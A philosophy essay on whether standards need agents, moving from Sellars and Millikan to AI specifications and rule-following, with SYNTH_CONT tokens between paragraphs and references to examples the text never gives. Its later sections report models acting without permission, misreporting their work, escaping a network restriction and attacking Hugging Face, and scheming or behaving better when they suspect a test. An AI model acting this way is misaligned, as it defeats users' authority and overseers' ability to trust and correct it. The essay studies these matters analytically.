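Chrisman thinks the clock supports at most the conditional reading, and this seems right. Suppose a town abolishes the post of clock keeper, and the chimes start striking seven minutes late. One could say that the council now ought to appoint somebody. But if the same clock is in a house whose owner has died without heirs, its chimes are just as late, even though no council has a duty to look after it.

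For the child, Chrisman prefers the existential reading. If the boy ought to be able to tie his shoes by age four, then somebody ought to teach him, and normally his parents ought to. It isn't enough to say that *if* anyone is responsible for him, that person ought to teach him. If his parents die, most people would say that the duty passes to relatives or to the state.

But the difference between the boy and the clock may have little to do with standards. Adults owe children care, which includes teaching them useful skills, while nobody owes a clock anything. Because the boy is a child, we would expect someone to have a duty to teach him even if we had never stated a standard for shoe-tying.

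Outrage at genocide suggests the universal reading, because promoting it seems to be everybody's business. But Chrisman relies heavily on the qualification "other things being equal", since people also have duties to mind their own business and may have something more important to do than influence other people's feelings. A nurse on a night shift does nothing wrong by attending to her patients instead. Sellars applied the same pattern to sympathy for the bereaved, where Chrisman finds our intuitions less clear. It is easier to believe that everyone ought to promote outrage at genocide than sympathy for a stranger's widow. This suggests that the universal duty comes from the seriousness of genocide rather than the form of the sentence.

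### The bomb and the word "responsible"

A bomb that fizzles is a bad bomb, but hardly anyone would conclude that somebody ought to make it scatter shrapnel through a crowd. Chrisman hopes the standard implies only that if someone is responsible for a bomb's spreading shrapnel, that person ought to make it do so. He adds that, morally speaking, usually nobody has that responsibility.

This depends on what "responsible" means. Suppose a gang puts one of its members in charge of the fuse. He is responsible for the bomb in the same sense that a repairer is responsible for a clock. The conditional then implies that he ought to make the bomb explode properly, which is false if "ought" is meant as moral advice. To avoid this, we could count someone as responsible only if he really has a duty to make the thing meet its standard. But then the conditional means only that anyone with such a duty has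 that duty, which is equally true for a clock, a bomb and a cloud.

One solution is to use the same kind of "ought" for the thing and for the person. By the gang's standards the bomb ought to scatter shrapnel, so by those standards the man with the fuse ought to make sure it does. By a town's contract the clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, so by that contract the repairer ought to make it do so. We can't infer from either conclusion what anyone ought to do all things considered, and all things considered the man with the fuse ought to make sure the bomb doesn't scatter shrapnel.

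On this version the conditional isn't empty. The standard gives the *content* of the duty, which is the state that the duty-holder has to bring about. Something else, such as a contract, a job or parenthood, determines whether anyone has the duty and who that is. The clock, the child and the bomb fit this version, and so does genocide if being human is enough to make a person responsible.

Chrisman sets aside sentences such as "the party ought to start early", which mean that something would be desirable without implying that anyone in particular ought to act. A defender of the existential reading could also put the ownerless clock in this group and keep the rule that every real standard has a duty-holder. The rule would then be safe only because its defender reclassified each counterexample. The reclassification is also implausible for the clock, because a repairer who opened the case would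 find a worn part, and a party that began at nine has no such fault.

### Duties or intentions

Giromini thinks Sellars was wrong to say that "the clock ought to strike at quarter past" implies a further duty. In Giromini's revision, it implies somebody's intention, "I will make the clock strike at quarter past".

Giromini's argument starts from the repairer's reasons. Suppose she fixes the clock because she expects to be paid, but the customer is a well-known swindler. Her plan was poor, yet the clock strikes as it should. Now suppose the customer is honest and she badly needs the money, but she can't repair the mechanism. The clock is still wrong, though her plan was sensible. So the quality of her reasons makes no difference to whether the clock meets its standard. He concludes that applying a standard only means comparing the state somebody was trying to bring about with the state that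 exists.

He then makes the stronger claim that there would be no standard without someone's intention. His example is stones in a stream. Erosion and rain put them there, and no arrangement of them is right or wrong. Once somebody decides to use them as stepping stones, a stone can be in the wrong place. If nobody were committed to a particular arrangement, we could still compare the actual arrangement with it, but we would only be describing a difference.

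This is convincing about the stones, but less so about things that already have a standard when people arrive. A traveler who finds an injured fox on the road may not intend to help it, but its leg is still broken. Giromini could reply that animals' legs are generally something people can treat, because he allows for standards that nobody in particular is pursuing. "The square shouldn't be so dirty" vaguely implies that the town hall should act. "Research in the humanities ought to matter more in political debate" doesn't clearly imply that anyone in particular should, and he says that its function is to put a state of affairs within reach of some possible intervention. He excludes only what no possible intervention could reach.

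These extensions weaken the idea that a standard needs somebody's intention until it requires only that somebody *could* intervene. Diseases are a good way to test that requirement.

### Diabetes before insulin

A healthy pancreas makes insulin, which lets the body use sugar. In type 1 diabetes it makes almost none. In 1880 a child with this disease would soon die, and no doctor knew that the pancreas was involved. In 1889 Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering removed a dog's pancreas, and the dog became diabetic. Doctors then had good reason to suspect the organ, but they had nothing to give their patients. In January 1922 a team in Toronto gave a fourteen-year-old boy the first injections of insulin.

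A diabetic child's pancreas failed in the same way in 1880, 1900 and 1922, but people's duties changed. In 1880 nobody was in a position to look for a treatment in the right place. In 1900 perhaps physiologists ought to have been looking for one, but a doctor still had no way to make up for what the pancreas failed to do. In 1922 a doctor who had insulin ought to have given it to a diabetic patient. If the standard for the pancreas consisted in somebody's duty, or guaranteed one, it should have changed along with the duties.

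Sellars's formula includes the words "where possible", so a defender can say that nobody had a duty before 1922 and that the implication is therefore still true. This reply saves the implication, but only by allowing a standard to hold at a time when nobody has to do anything, which the existential reading rules out.

A defender could also look for some other duty. The doctor in 1900 ought to have comforted the child and told the parents the truth. But these are duties to the child, and even fulfilling them perfectly would not have changed the pancreas. A duty to search for a cure is closer to what Sellars had in mind. Giromini describes a similar case, in which a standard that people can't yet meet calls on them to create the conditions for meeting it. But it is hard to say who had this duty in 1900. A country doctor with two hundred patients didn't, and a physiologist studying the eye would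 have done nothing wrong by continuing that work.

Giromini's example of a dripping tap supports the same conclusion, although he uses it for a different purpose. A man changes the washer, then the valve, then the whole tap, but it keeps dripping. These failures give him reason to doubt that he knows how to fix taps, but no reason to doubt that taps shouldn't drip. Doctors before 1922 were in a similar position for much longer.

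People eventually learned to treat diabetes, so it doesn't refute the weaker claim that somebody must be able to intervene at some time. The broken flagellum of a bacterium that lived before there were any agents is a harder case for that claim. Nobody could ever have repaired it, so Giromini would have to say that it merely differed from other flagella. On the deflationary reading of biological standards, it was still defective.

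### Bearers, duty-holders and communities

A standard might require agents because it can apply only to agents, because someone must have a duty to see that it is met, or because a community must establish it. People who say that norms require agents don't always make clear which of these they mean.

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that standards apply only to agents. Sellars's main example is a clock, and his learners meet standards before they can grasp any. Requiring an agent is more plausible for some kinds of standard. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's account of language, gives the example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" when it sees something red. It may be as reliable as a person, but on his view it doesn't claim that anything is red, because it doesn't understand what follows from something being red or what would rule it out. So the standards for *claims*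 don't apply to the parrot, though its owner may still hold it to a standard for when it ought to squawk.

Sellars defended the view that a standard for a thing requires someone who has a duty to act. The examples of a clock without an owner and an untreatable disease count against this view. The conditional reading is consistent with both examples, but it allows that no one may have such a duty.

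The view that a standard requires a community has the most support. In *El padre, el hijo y la hija* (2020), a Spanish translation of her article, Millikan writes that Sellars saw the norms of language as essentially social in origin and function. She thinks Brandom agrees on the essentials. He prefers the word "practices" to "conventions" because other philosophers had analyzed conventions as resting on prior beliefs and intentions, which he and Sellars hold that people can't have before they have a language. On Brandom's account, a community institutes norms by treating what its members do as correct or incorrect. If a woman says she will return a book on Friday, she comes to owe it on Friday because the others treat her as owing it then.

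Sellars gave the community a further role in morality. Klemick, in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, reads him as analyzing moral "ought"-statements as expressions of collective intentions derived from a shared commitment to the general welfare. This analysis fits the case of genocide well, because if "people ought to feel outrage" expresses something we intend, each of us already has a part in bringing it about. It is a poor fit for the bomb, since a commitment to the general welfare doesn't require a bomb to scatter shrapnel.

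Millikan accepts none of the three requirements as a general rule, because she puts natural selection in the trainers' place. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the angle of the dance indicates the direction of the flowers. Selection favored bees that matched their dancing and following to the location of nectar, because their colonies gathered more food. Sellars had pointed only to a pattern in this behavior, but Millikan also finds a standard in it. A dance that sends the other bees to a bare field fails to do what dances are for, even though no bee has ever had a view about how bees ought to dance.

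She extends this to human speech. Speakers keep using a word in a certain way, and hearers keep responding to it, because this has usually served both. That history of success determines what the word is for. A parent's corrections help to pass the usage on, but the word would have a function even if children picked it up without correction.

The example of clocks supports Brandom's view. When a country puts its clocks forward in spring, a clock that nobody has touched is an hour slow the next morning because the community has changed what counts as the right time. Similarly, the standard of tying one's shoes by age four wouldn't exist among people who go barefoot. But no community's decision could have made a diabetic child's pancreas healthy, and bees danced long before there were communities of people to judge their dances. So a community seems necessary for the standards that people set,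 but not for those that apply to organs and bee dances.

A philosopher who ties norms to people's reasons could still deny that the bee's dance breaks a norm, but her denial would follow from how she uses the word "norm", not from these cases.

### Specifications of how a model should behave

People set most of the standards for AI systems in use today. A developer may write in a published specification that the assistant should stay within the task the user has authorized. This sentence states at least an ought-to-be, though it reads like an instruction. It describes how the assistant should behave, and a model can fall short of it without understanding it. A further question is whether a model can also take such a sentence as a rule for itself, and so have a duty of its own.

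The developers can reason, as Sellars's trainers do, that because assistants ought to stay within the authorized task, they themselves ought to choose examples, rewards and tests that make this likely. The resulting behavior closely fits his definition of pattern-governed behavior, because training strengthens some tendencies and weakens others whether or not the model intends anything. Rules about what to avoid also matter a great deal here, as he thought they did in language, because an assistant that carries out a thousand useful steps and one forbidden step may do more harm than one that does nothing.

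Sellars's parents correct their children themselves, whereas developers often leave the scoring to a second model. That model is a trainer in the sense that its scores shape the assistant's behavior, but presumably the scores don't come from reasoning about what assistants ought to be like. To apply Sellars's explanation, we have to look to the people who built the scoring model and chose to use it. If they built it badly, the assistant may score very well while conforming badly to the specification.

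The conditional reading helps divide up the duties. Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent to sort its incoming mail, and the agent sends a client an answer that nobody approved. The specification supplies the content of the duties, since it describes an agent that doesn't send unapproved answers. Who has which duty depends on what each party has taken on and what it can control. The developer can change the model's parameters, so it ought to train the model to ask first. The firm can't retrain the model, but it can withhold the agent's power to send mail. The lawyer who set the task can say plainly what she wants. The firm can't excuse itself by pointing to the developer's failure, because each had its own duty.

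As with clocks, there may be nobody left to repair a model that goes wrong. Suppose a company publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download and then goes out of business. A student runs the model on his own computer, and it deletes his photographs while tidying a folder. The model went wrong by the company's specification, although the company no longer exists. The student now decides what the model may change or delete. If he deletes his copy and nobody else runs the model, nobody has to repair it, but it would still overstep if somebody ran it.

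A developer can't create or abolish such a standard at will, even though it writes the specification. If the company deleted the sentence about authorized tasks, a model that overstepped would no longer violate the specification, but it would still exceed what the user had authorized. Similarly, if I ask a guest to fetch a book from my study and he reads my letters while he is there, he has gone beyond what I allowed, even if his own rulebook permits it. The practice of giving and respecting permission belongs to the wider community, and a specification can make it more exact without being its source.

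### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI acted on a standard of this kind. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped its plan to release the model in October because the model had not met its standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

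OpenAI had designed the model to finish demanding tasks with little human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in some tests the model continued a project without asking for permission, relied on external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of how well a model does what people want. All these reports rely on OpenAI's account and Jain's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. They don't give error rates or the threshold the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell.

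The standard applied to the model, and OpenAI had the duty to make sure the model met it. A company spokesperson seems to have accepted this. According to reporter.gr, the spokesperson said that people want to know that AI is being developed safely, and that this starts with what companies like OpenAI do. The spokesperson also said that governments have an important role in setting strong standards, and that the policies should cover the whole industry. This second remark matters to anyone who wants the standard to last, because a company can lower a standard it sets for itself.

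Sellars's formula, that one ought to bring it about that the thing is as it ought to be, doesn't quite describe what OpenAI did. Shelving the model didn't stop it from overstepping in tests, but it kept the model away from people who might have relied on it. Similarly, a clock keeper who can't repair a clock may stop the hands or hang a notice on the door so that nobody misses a train. This doesn't fix the clock, but the standard gave her reason to do it. So a standard can lead to duties to warn people or to withhold or withdraw a product, as well as duties to repair it.

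OpenAI also had more than one standard to consider. The model had improved on what the company calls laziness, the tendency to give up or cut corners when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist through obstacles. A model that asked for permission before every step would never exceed its authority, but few people would want to use it. The qualification "other things being equal" matters here because the two standards conflict. The developer can't settle what to do from either one alone, and she has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. OpenAI evidently judged that persistence didn't make up for overstepping in a product for the public.

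The decision applied to one model, and OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the company gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision. Sellars stated his principle for *kinds* of thing, such as clock chimes in general rather than the chimes of one clock. A developer can act on a standard for its models as a kind by building the next one better, even if it never repairs the one that fell short.

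An incident a week earlier shows a different sort of duty. Mint reports that on 20 September an agent in training, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot, though it was supposed to work offline. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The model was already departing from its standard during the 15 minutes before anyone knew, when nobody could have responded. After the alert somebody could act, so it is fair to ask whether two and a half hours was too long.

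### Shortfalls with nobody at fault

A person is at fault if she ought to have done something, could have done it, and didn't. So showing that somebody is at fault takes more than showing that a thing fell short. The worn-out car discussed earlier fell short, for example, but no manufacturer does wrong by making a car that eventually wears out.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict or control what they will do after training and so can't fairly be blamed for it. The argument is weaker than it looks if it depends on makers being to blame only for the particular acts they could predict. A dog's owner may not know whom it will bite, but if she knows that it bites, she should keep it on a lead. Developers likewise know that AI agents sometimes overstep, and they can test for this and limit the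 damage.

But testing can't remove every shortfall. Suppose a developer runs an agent on 10,000 varied tasks and it never exceeds its authority. An agent that oversteps in about 3 of every 10,000 tasks would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. If it handled a million tasks a day, it would overstep about 300 times a day. If the developer has tested as thoroughly as anyone reasonably could, told its customers about the remaining risk and limited what the agent can do unsupervised, the agent may still exceed its authority even though nobody has breached a duty.

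For some tasks, such as running a reactor, a developer is at fault for releasing an agent that might ever overstep. If that were a general rule, anyone who sells a ladder would also be at fault, because a buyer might fall from it. Like the claim that every false answer shows a design error, such a rule makes somebody guilty by definition.

Fault can also be hard to find because many people contributed a little. The developer's tests missed an unusual case, the law firm gave the agent slightly more access than it needed, and the lawyer's request was slightly vague. Each of these may have been reasonable, yet the client still received an answer that nobody approved. Someone can still be at fault when several people were involved, since often one of them had been warned.

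GPT-6.1 Astra may fall short without anyone being at fault, but we can't tell from the published reports. A training run can produce a model that oversteps more than its predecessor even when everyone did their work properly, and companies run tests to find out whether this has happened. But the developers may instead have rewarded persistence too heavily and ignored early signs of trouble. Jain's remark about a trade-off is compatible with either explanation. OpenAI would more clearly have been at fault if it had known about the results and released the model anyway without further safeguards.

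Even when nobody did wrong beforehand, somebody may have to act afterward. Chrisman finds both earlier and later duties behind standards for belief. If a man ought not to believe that the earth is flat, his teachers ought to have taught him better, and the people around him now ought to offer him evidence. Even if his teachers did everything they should have, his friends would still have a reason to talk to him. Likewise, once the firm learns that its agent wrote to a client without permission, it ought to tell the client, correct the answer and remove the agent's ability to send mail, even if nobody was to blame. It may also owe the client compensation, since many legal systems make people pay for some kinds of harm without proof of fault.

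## Whether an AI system can follow a rule of action

A developer's statement that an agent ought to ask before deleting files is an ought-to-do for the agent only if the agent can take it as an instruction. Sellars's account of children suggests when an agent can do this. Once the girl who has learned the word "dog" notices that she has called a fox a dog, corrects herself and takes more care next time, she is training herself as her father trained her. Trainers act on ought-to-do's, so they now apply to her too.

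Language models already do things that look like following a rule of action. An agent may reread its own code, write that it has broken an instruction, and undo the damage. It can save a note for later tasks, such as "ask before deleting anything in the photo folder", which can change what it does without changing its parameters. Models also help change parameters. In Constitutional AI, a method that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes its own replies using written principles and rewrites them, and further training makes replies like the rewritten ones more likely.

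It is unclear whether this meets Sellars's criterion. The girl corrects herself because she understands that "dog" is the wrong word for a fox. If the model's criticism is only another trained pattern, it is one more case of conforming. But the girl's first self-corrections were probably copied from her father too, and Sellars doesn't say when copying becomes criticism. Later accounts disagree about whether the further requirement is a special architecture, a place in a community or a certain kind of flexibility.

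### Sarma's two conditions

Sarma argues that no system trained the way current language models are could respond to norms. She distinguishes rules, such as "do not output X", from norms, such as "do not assert anything without evidence". People can list rules in advance and enforce them with a filter, but a norm also covers situations that nobody foresaw.

Sarma holds that a brain, a machine or an institution must have two capacities to count as an agent, and that having both is sufficient. She calls them incommensurability and apophatic responsiveness. Incommensurability is the capacity to treat some boundaries as impermissible to cross, whatever the system would gain by crossing them. Apophatic responsiveness is the capacity to stop at once when such a boundary is threatened. In her example, an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating the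 best course from the meaningless readings, while a human pilot stops because it is impermissible to continue on them.

She supports the second condition with a regress argument. Any finite system makes mistakes, so it needs something to detect them. If the detector works by reasoning, it relies on the same capacity that may have failed, so it needs a second detector, and so on. The alarm must therefore interrupt the reasoning from outside, as pain makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove.

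Sarma thinks that a system trained by reward can't hold a standard that it won't trade away, and can't halt. Training improves a single number, so accuracy, politeness and safety all have to go on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it once pleasing the user is worth 101. The system also can't halt, because it always produces the output with the highest score. A violation only lowers an output's score, so the system moves on to the next-best output.

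She doesn't think developers can fix this. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only lowers the score for complying, and a cleverly worded prompt can raise it again. A safety filter manages the system from outside. Constitutional AI turns its principles into one more part of the score. She also rejects the suggestion that larger models might come to respond to norms anyway, because she thinks scale can't remove a contradiction.

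### From training to running

Whether there is a contradiction depends on what she calls constitutive optimization, in which maximizing an objective determines every change of state and every output. This fairly describes a training algorithm, but not a trained model in use. Usually nothing computes a reward while a model is answering a question. The software picks each fragment of text according to the network's probabilities.

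Training by reward selects *models* by how well their replies score on average. The selected model doesn't necessarily compare possible replies and pick the best. Developers also commonly subtract a penalty from the reward if the model drifts too far from its earlier version. If *r* is the reward for a reply and *β* is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the reply's earlier probability by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/*β*). Suppose two replies were equally likely at first and earn rewards of 2 and 1, with *β* = 1. A perfectly trained model would still give the worse reply about 27 percent of the time.

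Setting the software to pick the most probable fragment every time wouldn't make the model a maximizer either. Suppose a reply can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4). The best continuation after A has a probability of 0.5, and the best after B has a probability of 0.9. The software picks A and produces a reply with a probability of 0.30, although the best reply beginning with B has a probability of 0.36.

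Sarma correctly says that a system that picks a worse word by chance hasn't halted out of respect for a norm. But her proof that a model can't halt assumes that the model always outputs the highest-scoring sequence, and it doesn't. The model does always maximize a score that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else, but a judge and a falling stone maximize scores of this kind too. When she defends human agency, Sarma similarly observes that any behavior can be redescribed as optimization.

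Sarma's defense of human agency creates a further problem for her argument. A critic might say that if optimization excludes agency, then people aren't agents, because evolution optimized them for reproduction. Sarma replies that people carry out particular adaptations without tracking reproductive success as they act, and that the ability to override an impulse is one of those adaptations. But the same could be true of a trained network. The agents that ran past the coin were trained with a reward for coins, but they acquired a habit of running to the right.

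Sarma could answer that training sets all of a network's parameters, while evolution leaves much of a brain to growth and experience. That difference is real, but a process can shape every part of a thing without the thing repeating the process. A lathe shapes a whole chair leg, but the leg doesn't shape anything. This removes her reason for thinking that no network could have her two capacities, though it doesn't show that any network has them.

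### Whether the two conditions draw the right line

Even when a system's replies are scored on a single scale, some gains may never be large enough to justify a false reply. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can never earn more than 50, an accurate reply always scores higher than a false one. Training might then produce a network that rules out false replies first and compares only the rest. Sarma objects that even an infinite penalty belongs to the logic of maximizing. But a network that worked this way would have a boundary, regardless of how the scoring that produced it worked. It would take experiments to find out whether training actually produces such networks.

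The conditions are also too broad. A household fuse melts when the current exceeds its rating, regardless of any benefit from keeping the lights on, and it interrupts the current directly, but nobody thinks it responds to a norm. Sarma requires the alarm to be an integral part of the system and to detect a *normative* mismatch. Requiring it to be integral doesn't clearly exclude a fuse, which is part of a building's wiring. Requiring it to detect a normative mismatch does, but if the alarm must recognize that something is wrong, then this recognition is what we wanted her to explain.

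Her first condition also excludes too much. A woman who has promised to meet a friend for lunch will break that promise if she has to take an injured child to hospital. She still follows the rule about promises, which is why she calls to apologize. Other considerations can override most rules that people follow, so requiring absolute boundaries suits a ban on torture better than it suits office rules.

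The regress shows that no monitor can guarantee its own reliability. But an alarm that doesn't reason, such as pain, has no guarantee either, since people with nerve damage may not feel a hot stove. A monitor can work without anything else confirming that it works.

Sarma also cites as evidence that language models agree with users' false statements, and that some prompts, called jailbreaks, get them to do what training taught them to refuse. These failures are good evidence that particular boundaries are weak. But she says that people who give way to pressure have the capacity to stop and have failed to exercise it. If giving way is compatible with having the capacity, the same behavior in a model can't show that the model lacks it, and only the argument about optimization could.

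In her last reply, Sarma says that demanding empirical proof of this kind of halting amounts to denying that norms can govern anything. That is too strong, because a critic can accept that people respond to norms and still ask for evidence that they do so through these two capacities.

### Standing conferred by a practice

Sarma compares a witness with a courtroom recording. Both may produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness has obligations about what she says. Sarma attributes this difference to something inside the witness. Another view attributes it largely to how other people treat her, since they can cross-examine her and charge her with perjury.

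Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops a view of this kind from Brandom's work. Being bound by a norm means holding a position in a practice whose members assess one another. Others can challenge or sanction the holder, who bears the consequences if they stop treating her as entitled to her claims. Fenoglio says that a language model holds no such position, so its reply can be wrong without being the model's mistake. In an exchange between a person and a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people answer for what happens, and the model's output counts for something only if people take it up.

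Fenoglio argues that more capable models wouldn't change this, because no behavior can show that a system holds a position. He applies the same reasoning to conventions that groups of models develop among themselves. He considers these conventions stable patterns that become norms only if people at some stage treat them as norms. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system a position of its own.

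Fenoglio also discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He describes it as "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". People had set the objective, the permissions and the boundary, and human institutions answered for the breach.

But the practice of holding something to a rule can't make it able to follow the rule. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a child. The court treated her as answerable to the law, but she couldn't follow it. Fenoglio could reply that the practice has to be reciprocal and that the sow couldn't dispute the charge. This is plausible, but it means that following a rule depends partly on the follower's abilities.

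A practice also cannot take away someone's ability to follow a rule by refusing to recognize it. Courts in slave-owning states often refused to hear testimony from enslaved people, who still understood what it was to tell the truth or keep a promise. Following a rule depends on what someone understands and why she acts, while being accountable depends partly on how others treat her.

The law firm whose agent sent an unapproved answer can revoke the agent's permission to send mail. This resembles a sanction, but the firm would also stop using a faulty drill. It would be more like a sanction if the agent could contest the decision, and if the reason for the decision made the agent more careful in other tasks.

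### Conforming, following and taking part

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes norm conformance from norm participation. A program that labels pictures conforms to a norm if it prints "there is a tiger" whenever it receives a picture of one. If a person says the same thing and a friend objects, she can appeal to a standard, for example that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. The friend can deny that the standard applies here, or ask who says that people should use the words that way. In this exchange, both are participants, because they treat norms as reasons that they can offer, request and challenge.

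Such exchanges are common. Schlangen cites a study of several languages in which speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. He also doesn't think a sufficiently accurate program would make the distinction pointless, because that would require a single correct set of answers, and a category like "weed" probably doesn't have one.

In 2022 Schlangen judged that language systems were capable only of conformance. Current models do much of what he found missing, since they routinely explain a classification, ask what a user meant or object to an instruction. These abilities don't change his other point, that a system can't "suffer the consequences" of a false claim, so the organization that deploys it has to take on its commitments.

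Taking part in discussion and argument about a norm is also different from following it. A hermit may keep a vow of silence without ever discussing it. A dishonest employee may know every clause of the expenses policy, and win arguments about it, while padding his own claims. Language models have learned from a lot of human argument about norms, so we should expect them to argue well about a rule whether or not they follow it. A fluent justification is evidence that a model knows the rule, but to learn whether the model follows it, we have to find out whether the rule affects what the model does.

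### Commitments that survive pressure

Some philosophers think that the right functional organization is enough to make a system a responsible agent. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a testable version of this view in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. On his account, a system is committed to a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal as well as it can when its limitations change. Researchers could test this by making the goal harder or easier to reach and seeing whether the system adjusts its strategy. Conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being committed to it, because we blame people for breaking norms they are committed to, and a system may conform by luck or only under easy conditions.

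His main example is veganism. One woman eats meat only when she is starving. A second eats it when she is starving or when refusing would embarrass her host. The first woman's commitment is stronger, because only some of the conditions that defeat the second woman's commitment also defeat hers. A third woman eats meat only when refusing would embarrass her host, so her commitment can't be ranked against the first woman's. Commitments therefore come in degrees, but they can't all be ranked against each other.

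The method can also distinguish people who behave alike. Suppose two men both eat meat when starving. One thinks he is doing wrong, but the other's principle makes an exception for survival. With more willpower, the first might refuse the meat, but the second would still eat it.

Fleig-Goldstein concludes that language models have genuine but limited commitments. His example is that GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4 kept to 6. He thinks a dog trained not to take food from the table may also have a commitment, though usually one too weak to make it responsible. Models fail in unfamiliar ways, so he says we will have to decide afresh which of their limitations excuse a failure and which show that they aren't competent to be held responsible.

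His account may be too generous, because it allows a normative commitment to any end, including winning at chess. A chess program that searches differently when it has less time would then have some normative commitment. A resourceful burglar is also persistent and adaptable, but he isn't following a rule that requires burglary. Persistence is good evidence that a system has an end. To follow a rule, the system must also let the rule limit how it pursues its other ends.

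### The option of acting wrongly

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, sets a higher standard because he asks what would make a machine deserve moral praise. He imagines a maintenance robot, MU14, that needs to get through a doorway where a co-worker, Frank, is standing. The robot believes that shocking Frank with its taser would clear the doorway, but also that doing so is morally impermissible. It endorses the moral rule by believing that it is right to let the second belief override the first. If it held back only to avoid being taken apart, it would behave correctly but deserve no praise.

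A robot that can endorse a moral rule for reasons can also reject one. Podschwadek thinks a capable reasoner might find reasons to reject our moral rules, since they are incomplete and sometimes conflict. A robot with full moral autonomy could therefore choose to act wrongly. A manufacturer could perhaps prevent this by making the robot unable to review its moral rules, but the robot would then be good only "in the sense that a sharp knife is a good knife".

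Following a rule doesn't require everything that moral praise requires. A clerk who files letters by date only because his employer pays him to is still following the filing rule. Likewise, an AI system might be subject to ordinary ought-to-do's even if it isn't a candidate for moral praise.

The meaning of "the option" is also unclear. A woman who couldn't bring herself to hurt a child isn't less admirable for that. Podschwadek could reply that her own judgment stops her, and that she was able to examine the rule and reject it. On this reading, an agent needn't be at all likely to do wrong to have the option, but its acceptance of the rule must depend on its reasons. A constraint that holds regardless of those reasons would prevent this, but a firm conviction wouldn't. A model's susceptibility to jailbreaks doesn't show that it has the option, since it may break a rule under a strange prompt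 without reconsidering the rule.

### Training models to reason from a specification

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment that bears on whether a model can act on a written rule. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from a short specification before acting. The specification's central principle was to take no covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Another was to uphold the other principles because transparency is right, and not simply because the model had been told to. This is close to the third of MU14's beliefs, though training a model to write such a sentence doesn't ensure that it has the belief.

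The training had two stages. First, a model worked through problems with access to the specification, and the researchers used the good examples to train the model to reason the same way without seeing the specification. Then reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a grading model judged to comply with the specification.

The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments that differed from the training problems. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Some misbehavior remained, and the researchers found more when they searched for it in other ways.

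A trained model might write that the specification forbids hiding an error, that leaving the error out of its report would hide it, and that it will therefore report the error. This has the form of practical reasoning from a rule, like Smith's reasoning about what he was entitled to say. But the written reasoning may not produce the action. Sarma cites research in which the framing of a question influenced a model's answer, and the model then wrote a plausible justification that didn't mention the framing.

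The models also often wrote that they were probably being tested. When the researchers changed this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being tested and more if they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognizing tests.

Suppose a model classifies 90 percent of runs as tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4 percent of the rest. Its overall rate of covert action would be 0.4 percent, the same as o3's after training. In ordinary use, where it would rarely classify a run as a test, its rate would be close to 4 percent.

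An AI system that suspects it is being tested may still be following a rule sincerely. A learner taking a driving test knows that the examiner is watching, but she may keep to the speed limit because she cares about the rule. If she speeds up whenever she thinks nobody is watching, she is following a rule closer to "don't get caught".

Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether an AI system can follow a rule of action. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its authority in tests, so its training evidently hadn't made it reliably follow the rule against doing so. In the Hugging Face incident, METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The other 500 may have followed a rule against joining, or they may have been busy with something else or never learned of the plan. To know whether any of them followed a rule, we would need to know why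 they didn't join and what they would have done in other circumstances.

### Tests for following a rule

Suppose an agent is instructed to ask before deleting a user's files, and it has asked every time for a month. It may be following the rule, or it may only have a habit of asking whenever the word "delete" comes up. Some changes to the situation would help to show which.

The user could say that the agent may empty one particular folder without asking. An agent that follows the rule because of its purpose should then stop asking about that folder but keep asking about the rest. She could also give it a task that it could finish by moving files to a place that another program empties every night. The agent should still ask, even though the task doesn't include the word "delete". These cases test whether it knows what the rule requires and recognizes when it applies.

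The agent's motive is harder to test. Researchers could remove every sign of a test and give the agent a reason not to ask, such as a user who replies so slowly that the agent misses a deadline. They could also change the rule to "record deletions, but don't ask". If the agent still asks, the instruction wasn't controlling its behavior.

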